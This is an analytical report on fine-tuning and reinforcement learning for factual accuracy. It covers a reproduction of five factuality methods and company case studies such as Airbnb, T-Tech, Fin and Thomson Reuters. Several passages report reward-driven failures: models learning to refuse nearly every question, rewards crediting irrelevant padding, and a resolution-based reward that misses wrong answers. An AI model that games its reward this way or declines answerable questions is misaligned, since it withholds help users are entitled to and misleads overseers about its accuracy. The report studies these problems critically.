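In October 2026, Amatya and colleagues published the first independent reproduction of FLAME, FactAlign, KnowRL, FAITH and the method from *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, which they call FactGRPO. They first rebuilt each method as close to its original setup as they could, but none reproduced completely.

| Measure | Published | Reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| FLAME: gain on biographies over ordinary fine-tuning and DPO | +5.6 points | +2.6 points |
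| FLAME: win rate against that model | 51.2% | 37.7% |
| FactAlign: change in F1@100 | +24.8 points | −2.6 points |
| FactGRPO: precision on biographies | 25.9% → 47.1% | 35.8% → 36.9% |
| FactGRPO: supported claims per biography | 10.3 → 14.8 | 12.1 → 10.9 |
| FAITH: gain from reinforcement learning alone | +1.2 points | +0.3 points |

FactAlign's released model beat its starting model by 2.7 points. The retrained version showed no gain, but it left out the general conversation data that the original had mixed in. FactAlign also reported no gain without that data, so the reward alone may not have produced the published result.

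On 500 SimpleQA questions, KnowRL's released model declined to answer 93 percent, up from 10 percent, and the number it got right fell from nine to two. It seemed to do better than published because its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from 2.0 to 5.7 percent. In four of the researchers' own KnowRL runs, the model ended up refusing at least 97 percent of the time. Using a lower learning rate and doing a round of supervised fine-tuning first prevented this.

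Amatya and colleagues then applied all five methods to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and tested the resulting models under the same conditions. The table gives the share of right, wrong and declined answers.

| | SimpleQA: right | Wrong | Declined | TruthfulQA: right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 3.4% | 15.4% | 81.2% | 41.6% | 47.6% | 10.8% |
| FLAME | 3.2% | 11.7% | 85.1% | 42.4% | 46.8% | 10.8% |
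| FactAlign | 3.2% | 15.5% | 81.3% | 43.5% | 45.4% | 11.1% |
| KnowRL | 3.2% | 14.6% | 82.2% | 40.3% | 47.3% | 12.4% |
| FactGRPO | 5.2% | 53.4% | 41.4% | 23.1% | 40.1% | 36.8% |
| FAITH | 4.9% | 95.1% | 0.0% | 17.0% | 80.1% | 2.9% |

No method significantly improved accuracy on either SimpleQA or TruthfulQA. FactGRPO and FAITH got slightly more SimpleQA questions right but also gave many more wrong answers. For every thousand questions, FactGRPO gave 18 more right answers and 380 more wrong ones. On TruthfulQA, its accuracy fell by more than 18 points, though it gave fewer wrong answers because it declined more often. Nearly all of these changes came from the supervised stage, so they are poor evidence about the reward itself.

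The biographies showed no substantial gain either. The last column counts only supported claims that are relevant to the request.

| | Claims per biography | Supported claims | Precision | Precision, relevant claims only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 27.6 | 12.0 | 35.1% | 28.3% |
| FLAME | 23.5 | 10.6 | 33.8% | 29.4% |
| FactAlign | 27.1 | 11.7 | 34.3% | 28.4% |
| KnowRL | 29.8 | 11.3 | 28.1% | 23.7% |
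| FactGRPO | 25.4 | 10.1 | 34.2% | 30.1% |
| FAITH | 0.6 | 0.4 | 37.4% | 37.2% |

FAITH's precision on relevant claims was significantly higher than the untrained model's, but its biographies averaged three words. It had learned from short sample answers to trivia and science questions. The only other significant gain was in FactGRPO's F1@20 on relevant claims, which rose from 0.325 to 0.342. That gain was no longer significant when the researchers recalculated the scores with 23 claims as full recall instead of 20.

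Amatya and colleagues found true but irrelevant claims in 36 percent of FactGRPO's biographies, the lowest rate among the methods that produced long answers. In one biography, the model said it knew nothing about the garden designer Diego Suarez and then explained what garden designers do. This answer scored 0.93 on the precision term of the reward. The example shows that the reward can give credit for padding, but the 36 percent rate doesn't show that training made padding more common.

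### How much depends on the scoring

Changing the evidence affected the scores for long answers more than any of the methods did. When Amatya and colleagues checked the same biography claims against the person's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, the untrained model's precision fell from 35 to 14 percent, and FactGRPO went from slightly below the untrained model to significantly above it. The article supported only two-fifths of the claims that web search had supported. Many of the rest may be true but missing from Wikipedia, and the program counts a true claim without evidence the same as a false one.

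The results also depended on the judge. Regrading the TruthfulQA answers with gpt-oss-120b instead of GPT-4o changed up to a third of the grades and raised the untrained model's accuracy from 41.6 to 46.6 percent. That 5-point increase is larger than any method's improvement but much smaller than the losses from FactGRPO and FAITH, which remained large under both judges. The program that splits answers into claims was also unreliable. Two runs on the same answers produced identical lists of claims for fewer than half of them.

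Two of the researchers checked 300 claims by hand, 50 from each version of the model, without seeing the program's labels. They agreed with each other on 78 percent of the claims they both labeled. Where they agreed, the program's label matched theirs 84 percent of the time. The program was correct on 97 percent of the claims it accepted but only 65 percent of those it rejected.

The program therefore probably underestimates how much of a long answer is supported. If those rates held for all biography claims, the share of supported claims from the untrained model would be about 62 percent instead of 43. This is a rough estimate, because the researchers didn't choose the 300 claims to be representative. Used as a reward, such a checker would often penalize correct statements. The irrelevance labels were even less reliable. The researchers confirmed only 55 percent of them, so the rates of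 padding are probably too high as well.

### How the reproduction compares with the positive papers

Amatya and colleagues used one 8-billion-parameter model, trained only LoRA adapters, and ran each method once, with smaller budgets than the original studies. They trained FactGRPO for 400 steps, about a tenth as many as the published run, which updated all the weights. They tested FAITH without its retrieval step and trained the FLAME model on answers from an older Llama rather than its own. These conditions could easily hide a real improvement.

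Chen and colleagues' experiment with VeriScore is better evidence on whether a reward like FactGRPO's can work. A different team, training a different model, also got a large rise in precision, with a fall in answer quality similar to the one Meta's researchers saw without their quality term. Claim-checking rewards can probably raise precision if training runs long enough. But the gains in both studies depend on automatic checkers, and neither study shows what a company with a small budget would get.

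The best-supported benefit is that models make fewer false claims by being more cautious. Chen and colleagues' model and the KnowRL models gave far fewer wrong answers without getting more questions right. CorVer is the main exception. It improved accuracy on questions that have stored answers, where mistakes in splitting and checking claims don't affect the score. CorVer was not among the five methods that Amatya and colleagues retrained, so an independent test that reports its wrong answers and refusals separately would be very useful.

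### Checking against a company's own records

The insurer can avoid several of these problems because it sets its own terms. A researcher who can't find evidence for a claim about a garden designer doesn't know whether the claim is false or the evidence is just hard to find. But if the complete terms for a policy contain no cancellation fee, an answer that says there is a £25 fee is wrong. The insurer's checker should therefore reject unsupported claims about its policies, as well as contradicted ones.

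The company's records contain facts that no web search could supply, such as when each customer bought their policy. A program can read the purchase date and policy type, pick the correct terms, compute the deadline and compare it with the date in the assistant's answer, without using a language model as a judge. The assistant needs the same record and terms in its input, or the reward would train it to guess the date.

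The insurer can prevent padding by rewarding only coverage of the facts that its staff have listed as necessary for each question. An extra fact about home insurance then earns nothing, even if it is true. A wrong statement should still lower the reward even if it isn't on the list, and detecting such statements requires a model judge that is given the relevant clause. As in testing, staff should recheck the judge's rejections first.

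Suppose an assistant gets 1 point for a right answer, −9 for a wrong one and 0 for declining. If it starts out right 60 percent of the time, it loses an average of 3 points per answer. Unless it can already tell its right answers from its wrong ones, it will quickly learn to decline every question. This can happen even with accurate grading and a milder rule. In four of Yue and Vance's six runs with the answer key, on one model and dataset, the model ended up answering "I don't know" to every question. The insurer could start with a smaller penalty and raise it as accuracy improves, while counting refusals on questions that the supplied terms answer.

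If the records are out of date, the program will reward outdated deadlines. Someone who knows the terms should therefore work out the deadlines for a few dozen customers by hand before the first run, and again whenever the terms change.

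## What companies have measured

Companies that train a model on their own queries and their staff's judgements mostly publish figures on how often staff use its drafts, how many conversations it completes without staff, and how much time it saves. These figures can all improve while the model's answers to customers still contain the same factual error, such as 30 days instead of 21. A few companies have also measured accuracy, but usually after changing several things at once.

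### Feedback from agents on live cases

Airbnb's assistant drafts replies for support agents, using passages that a search retrieves from guides, policies and past cases. *Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which 40 agents gave feedback while handling more than 5,000 cases for US customers. For each case, an agent compared two drafts, recorded whether they used one and why, rated the retrieved passages, and named any document the search had missed.

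The answering model, Mixtral 8x7B, had already been trained with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and ORPO on earlier feedback that Airbnb collected outside live cases. The researchers trained it again with ORPO on equal parts old and new examples. The trial therefore measures how much new feedback adds after both steps, and can't show the effect of human feedback on a model that has had none.

| | Before retraining | Retrained on offline feedback | Retrained on feedback from live cases |
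|---|---|---|---|
| Response correctness | 0.851 | 0.868 | 0.882 |
| Helpfulness | 0.658 | 0.691 | 0.713 |
| Citation correctness | 0.097 | 0.112 | 0.134 |
| Relevant passages among the top eight | 0.357 | 0.394 | 0.410 |

Agents judged whether responses were correct by checking their facts and adherence to policy. If the score is the share of correct answers, errors fell by about a fifth, from 14.9 to 11.8 percent. But Airbnb also retrained its retrieval models on the agents' feedback, as the last row shows, so the answering model received more relevant passages. Zhao and colleagues don't report a correctness score for the retrained answering model with the old retrieval models, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from preference training.

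The gain may also be partly due to chance. The researchers tested on a tenth of the data, which would be about 500 responses if each case supplied one answer. With two separate samples of that size, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 15 percent of the time.

Citation correctness measures the overlap between the documents the model cited and those a person cited. It is the number of documents both cited divided by the total number of different documents cited. If the model and the person each cite four documents and have one in common, the score is 1/7, or 0.14, which is about what the retrained system achieved. A low score doesn't prove that a citation is wrong, because two documents can support the same claim.

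In a separate test, the researchers trained the answering model only on pairs where the agent had marked one draft as better or significantly better. They then repeated the test with only the pairs where the agent had also used the draft.

| Training pairs | Helpfulness | Citation correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.694 | 0.123 |
| Strong preferences | 0.766 | 0.109 |
| Strong preferences, and the agent used the draft | 0.718 | 0.137 |

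Training on strong preferences produced the answers that scored highest for helpfulness but had the worst citations. The last row may have better citations because agents have a reason to check a draft they are about to send to a customer. The helpfulness score is partly circular. It combines the score of a model trained on people's preferences with GPT-4's answers to seven yes-or-no prompts, so training on preferences would tend to raise it.

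Helpfulness and citation correctness also improved by different amounts in other models. Fine-tuning on the same feedback raised Llama 3.2 3B's helpfulness by 71 percent and its citation correctness by 7 percent. For Llama 3.3 70B, the gains were 2 and 17 percent. An insurer that tracked only helpfulness would have wrongly concluded that the 3B model's citations improved more.

Agents preferred the retrained system's answers in 60 percent of comparisons and the old system's in 33 percent. They also used 4.5 percent more of the retrained system's drafts. Airbnb cut the time between model updates from three months to weeks. Reports of missing documents may be the most useful feedback for accuracy, since an assistant can't quote a clause that the search doesn't find. Reviewers agreed with 76.5 percent of these reports when agents made them during the case and 63.9 percent when agents made them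 afterwards, so the insurer's staff should report a missing clause while the case is still open. Timing made almost no difference for the other kinds of feedback.

### Learning from operators' corrections

T-Tech's support operators handle matters such as credit requests and account checks in software where they open procedures, fill in forms and write to customers. Borovkov, Rykov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B on logs of this work. The model predicts the operator's next action from the chat and the state of the screen.

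| Model | Right tool | Right action in full |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, untuned | 35.0% | 10.3% |
| GPT-5.2, prompted | 43.0% | 27.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, prompted | 47.8% | 32.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B after further pretraining and SFT | 79.2% | 65.5% |

This large gain came without any preference training. Part of it came from continued pretraining on operators' work and on questions and answers generated from the company's knowledge base, which raised action accuracy by 5 percent. An action counted as right only if it matched the operator's, so acceptable alternatives counted as errors. The prompted models also lacked a full description of the company's procedures, which the researchers thought would take an enormous effort to write. The test shows that a small model can learn a company's procedures without anyone writing them into a prompt, but that model might not beat today's best models if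 they were given a good manual.

T-Tech then had the model suggest actions to operators, who accepted or corrected them. The researchers used these corrections in two kinds of training, first adding 40,000 of them to 170,000 logged actions as sample answers. Accuracy on cases where operators had rejected a suggestion rose from 14.9 to 25.7 percent, and accuracy on the ordinary logs stayed at about 71 percent.

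Next they made preference pairs in which the operator's action was preferred over the model's rejected suggestion. Training on these pairs with DPO lowered action accuracy on production data from 76.0 to 70.0 percent. A related method, anchored preference optimization, lowered it to 68.7 percent.

Annotators examined samples from 9,370 rejections over four days to find out why operators had rejected the model's suggestions. They estimated that the model had made a mistake in 43 percent of cases. In 37 percent, the suggestion was acceptable, but the operator softened the wording, made an optional check or followed another permitted route. Another 7 percent involved things the model couldn't see or do, such as reading an attached image, and the rest fell into no clear group.

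Suppose the insurer's assistant drafts "You have 21 days" and an employee adds a friendly closing line. Training on the edited version as a sample answer does no harm, but using both versions as a preference pair in DPO also trains the model against the original, which was correct. Borovkov and colleagues suggest that the drop may also have occurred because the pairs overrepresented difficult cases and because the model could lower its loss by favoring whichever tool operators most often switched to. They did not test the three explanations separately.

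The same verdicts worked better in a critic, a second model that predicts whether an operator would accept an action. The software carries out the action if the critic's score is high enough and otherwise hands over to a person. The critic predicted operators' verdicts somewhat better than the answering model's own confidence did, with an F1 score of 74.0 percent compared with 71.0 percent. This use of noisy feedback is safer because an unfair rejection takes a few seconds of an operator's time and leaves the answering model unchanged.

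### Time saved at the same quality

T-Tech also has the strongest published test on live customers. Borovkov and colleagues randomly assigned customers to different versions of the service and measured how long operators spent on each customer.

| Comparison | Customers per group | Operator time per customer | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators alone, then automation | 15,500 | 227 s → 139 s | −39% |
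| Scripted chatbot, then automation | 77,000 | 125 s → 105 s | −16% |
| Automation with a person confirming the end, then without | 17,000 | 188 s → 150 s | −20% |

The paper gives the last change as 25 percent, but its averages imply 20 percent. The system completed 45 percent of sessions without an operator, including those where the customer didn't reply to it in time.

Evaluators scored chats from 0 to 100 for what T-Tech calls resolution correctness, without knowing which version had handled them. They found no significant difference in any of the three tests. With 400 chats a day, the margin of error on an average score is about 3 points for one day and about 1 point for a week, so a large decline would have shown up. The time savings therefore don't seem to have reduced quality much. The training also didn't make the service detectably more accurate than the operators it had learned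 from.

The score has a serious weakness as a measure of accuracy, because evaluators take off points for a missing greeting, filler words or a bad tone as well as for misinformation. A model that always greets people could give more false answers than an operator and still get the same score. T-Tech's evaluators already mark misinformation as a separate item, so the company could publish the misinformation rate separately.

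Most of the automated work was also different from answering questions. Operators accepted 85 to 92 percent of the suggested clicks, transfers and chat closures, but only 51 percent of the suggested messages. The insurer's assistant mainly writes messages.

### Resolution rates without a published method

Intercom sells Fin, an assistant that answers other companies' customers. Until 2026, Fin's answers came from models by OpenAI and Anthropic, most recently Claude Sonnet 4.0. Intercom's *Announcing Fin Apex* introduced a replacement, Apex 1.0, which was already handling nearly all of Fin's English chats and emails. Intercom told VentureBeat that it had started from an open-weight model, which it would not name. It trained the model on years of customer-service data and used reinforcement learning based on whether conversations were resolved.

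In Intercom's benchmarks, Apex 1.0 resolved 73.1 percent of issues without human help. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5 each resolved 71.1 percent, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 resolved 69.6 percent. Apex took 3.7 seconds to respond, 0.6 seconds less than the next fastest model, and cost about a fifth as much to run as the leading models. Intercom also cites a gaming company whose resolution rate rose from 68 to 75 percent overnight, but it picked that customer as an example, and the before-and-after comparison has no control group.

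Fin's best-known accuracy claim is that Apex 1.0 produces 65 percent fewer hallucinations than Sonnet 4.6, which had the lowest resolution rate of the three models Fin compared. The published figures include no hallucination comparison with GPT-5.4 or Opus 4.5. They also omit the actual rates, the number of conversations, the definition of a hallucination and who did the grading. Without the rates, readers can't tell whether false answers fell from 20 per hundred to 7 or from 2 to 0.7, since both are drops of 65 percent.

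To measure what the training did, Intercom would have to test the open-weight model before and after training, with the same retrieval. A comparison with Sonnet would not isolate that effect, even if it were well documented. The source of the improvement matters to a company deciding whether to train its own model, though buyers may reasonably not care about it.

The resolution rate can't substitute for a measure of factual accuracy. VentureBeat reports that the training taught the model to distinguish a resolved issue from a customer who is still frustrated, but a customer who was given a wrong deadline won't be frustrated until they discover the error. Intercom also charges client companies $0.99 per resolved interaction, so the model's reward and the company's revenue both depend on a measure that misses this error.

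By November 2026, Fin had released Apex 2.0 and reported 8.6 percent more confirmed resolutions and 16.5 percent fewer hallucinations than with version 1.0. Fin changed both the underlying model and the training data, so again the cause is unclear. In one part of its page, Fin claims that a separate model for multi-step procedures has "37% fewer hallucinations" than Claude Sonnet 5, and in another it claims 37 percent fewer "major hallucinations." These could be different claims, and the page doesn't describe a method that would show which is right.

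### A retrained model with tests of knowledge

Thomson Reuters published far more about its model, Thomson. Chen and colleagues at the company started with Qwen3.5-397B, an open-weight model that already followed instructions. They estimate the total cost at $40 million, mostly for research and infrastructure that the company can reuse. The computing for the final training run cost less than $450,000. The $40 million figure is the better guide for the insurer's budget, because a company needs to do research to work out what the final run should be.

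The training had four parts:

1. The researchers edited the weights to change how the model handles politically sensitive topics, then used DPO on answers chosen to match a public set of principles.
2. They continued pretraining on the company's documents and other selected text, with a budget of 200 billion tokens. This damaged some general abilities, so they averaged the new weights with the earlier ones.
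3. They used DPO in two stages, first on a broad mix of tasks and then on research with long documents.
4. They used reinforcement learning in two stages, with rewards from model judges and from programs.

They left out supervised fine-tuning (SFT) as a separate stage because it quickly made the model forget other abilities, even with varied data. Instead, they added an SFT term to the DPO loss, much as ORPO combines the two, and gave it more weight where a sample answer had to be factually exact.

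The published scores cover the model before training, after the first part of training, and at the end, which helps show where the changes came from. The general factuality score combines SimpleQA with FaithEval, which tests whether answers stay faithful to a supplied text.

| Test | Qwen3.5-397B | After the first part | Thomson |
|---|---|---|---|
| General factuality | 76.2 | 71.7 | 73.7 |
| Tax questions | 85.1 | 88.2 | 87.9 |
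| LegalBench, a public test of legal reasoning | 78.8 | 82.8 | 82.3 |
| Other legal reasoning tests | 66.5 | 70.8 | 73.2 |
| Legal agent tasks | 70.6 | 56.3 | 85.7 |
| Average of all tests | 73.0 | 73.6 | 78.5 |

The average rose by 5.5 points, while general factuality fell by 2.5. Chen and colleagues describe coding as the only area with mild forgetting, but factuality fell more than half as much as coding, which dropped 4 points. Most of the loss in factuality happened in the first part of training, and later training recovered less than half of it. In the smaller version of Thomson, factuality rose from 58.8 to 61.1, so a loss isn't inevitable.

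The tax and LegalBench scores reached their highest level after the first part of training, before the model had trained on any of the company's legal and tax documents, so those documents probably don't explain the gains. The later stages most clearly helped on agent tasks, where the model has to find material and work through it.

The reinforcement learning rewarded citations that support the claims attached to them. After the final stage, the average factuality score that a model judge gave research reports rose from 0.62 to 0.80. The new version did better on 30 of the 45 reports and worse on 15. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 4 percent of the time.

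For the smaller model, Chen and colleagues also tracked what happened to individual claims during the first stage of reinforcement learning:

| Claims in the model's answers | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Supported by the cited document | 47% | 65% |
| No citation | 13% | 1% |
| Citation not relevant | 19% | 14% |
| Contradicted by the cited document | Below 9% | Almost unchanged |

The model learned to cite, and to cite more relevant documents, but it contradicted its sources no less often. This is unsurprising given the reward. A supported claim earned 1 point, an uncited claim 0.1, and a contradicted claim 0, so replacing a contradiction with an uncited claim gained only 0.1 points. For the insurer, a contradicted claim such as "30 days (clause 7.1)" is much worse than an uncited one such as "21 days", so its reward should have a larger gap between the two.

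Thomson Reuters also ran a blind preference study with more than 3,000 conversations. In comparisons with GPT-5.6 Sol, experts preferred Thomson 54 percent of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 33 percent. But Thomson could search licensed legal databases and Reuters news, while its rivals searched the web. On general questions, where the databases helped less, experts preferred Thomson by 47 percent to 34. Chen and colleagues present the study as a comparison of whole systems. It provides little evidence of what the training contributed or how accurate the answers were.

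### Invented facts in hotel replies

The most direct measurement of false details comes from an academic study that used public data and did not deploy its model. In *Align Generative Artificial Intelligence with Human Preferences*, Wang and Ge (2026) trained Llama 2 70B to reply to TripAdvisor hotel reviews, using 1,200 reviews with the managers' real replies.

Those replies contain facts that appear nowhere in the review. One manager explained that the motel had been fully booked and its cheaper rooms were gone. Training on such a reply teaches the model to make up details, as with the insurer's "Your refund will be £84".

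Wang and Ge had GPT-4 extract such facts from each reply and added them to the model's input during training. Three people then read replies to 40 negative reviews and counted the details that the reviews did not support.

| Model | Invented facts per reply |
|---|---|
| Trained without the added facts | 5.83 |
| Trained with the added facts | 0.07 |
| Untuned, with retrieval | 0.28 |

The model in the first row also went through preference training. In every pair, the preferred answer was the manager's real reply, with all its unexplained details, and the rejected one was a GPT-4 reply in a less suitable style, which for negative reviews meant the wrong balance of explanation and sympathy. Because the preferences were about style, this training did not discourage the model from making up details.

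The trained model receives no list of facts when it answers a new review, so it probably avoids false details mostly by leaving details out. Evaluators still preferred its replies over GPT-4's in 72 percent of comparisons on negative reviews, and preferred GPT-4's in 7 percent. Both models are old, but a newer model trained on the same pairs will also learn to supply facts it doesn't have, because the flaw is in the data. Retrieval alone avoided nearly all of the invented details (third row), so a company that would rather not train a model could use retrieval instead.

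### When experts' judgements are the right answers

The investment firm Bridgewater trained models to sort financial documents by their relevance to its investors. According to *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks*, from Thinking Machines and Bridgewater, strong investors find such judgements difficult to explain, which makes them hard to put into a prompt. The paper defines accuracy as the share of documents that a model labels as the firm's investors would. On six tasks, Bridgewater's models did better than the leading models it tested.

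ZenML's *Fine-Tuning Financial Document Filtering with Expert Judgment* reports that GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, raised the average accuracy of a model with 235 billion weights from 44.8 to 73.5 percent. This is one of the largest accuracy gains any company has reported from reinforcement learning. The team wanted 80 percent, so it then changed the training method. Accuracy here means agreement with the investors' opinion, which is correct by definition. In contrast, the insurer's terms determine how many days it allows, regardless of what customers and reviewers think.

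### Accuracy apart from the other outcomes

The table also includes BMW and the Beijing heating company, which both compared training with retrieval.

| Case | Accuracy | Preference, use or resolution | Speed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airbnb | Response correctness 0.851 → 0.882, with retrieval also retrained | Won 60% of comparisons and lost 33%; use of drafts up 4.5% | Model updates in weeks instead of three months | – |
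| T-Tech | Resolution correctness unchanged, on a score that includes manner | 45% of sessions completed without an operator | Operator time down 39% compared with operators alone | – |
| Fin Apex 1.0 | 65% fewer hallucinations than Claude Sonnet 4.6, method unpublished | 73.1% resolved, against 69.6 to 71.1% for other models | 3.7 seconds per response | About a fifth of the leading models' |
| Thomson, large version | General factuality 76.2 → 73.7; tax questions 85.1 → 87.9 | Preferred to GPT-5.6 Sol 54% to 33%, with different data | – | $40 million in total, under $450,000 for the final run |
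| Hotel replies | 5.83 invented facts per reply without added facts in training, 0.07 with them | Preferred to GPT-4 72% to 7% on negative reviews | – | – |
| Bridgewater | Agreement with investors 44.8% → 73.5% | – | – | – |
| BMW, GPT-4o on manuals | No detectable change from fine-tuning | – | Answers cut from 166 tokens to 26 | Hosting about $15,000 a year |
| Heating company, without retrieval | Correct or partly correct 52.8% → 91.5% | – | – | – |
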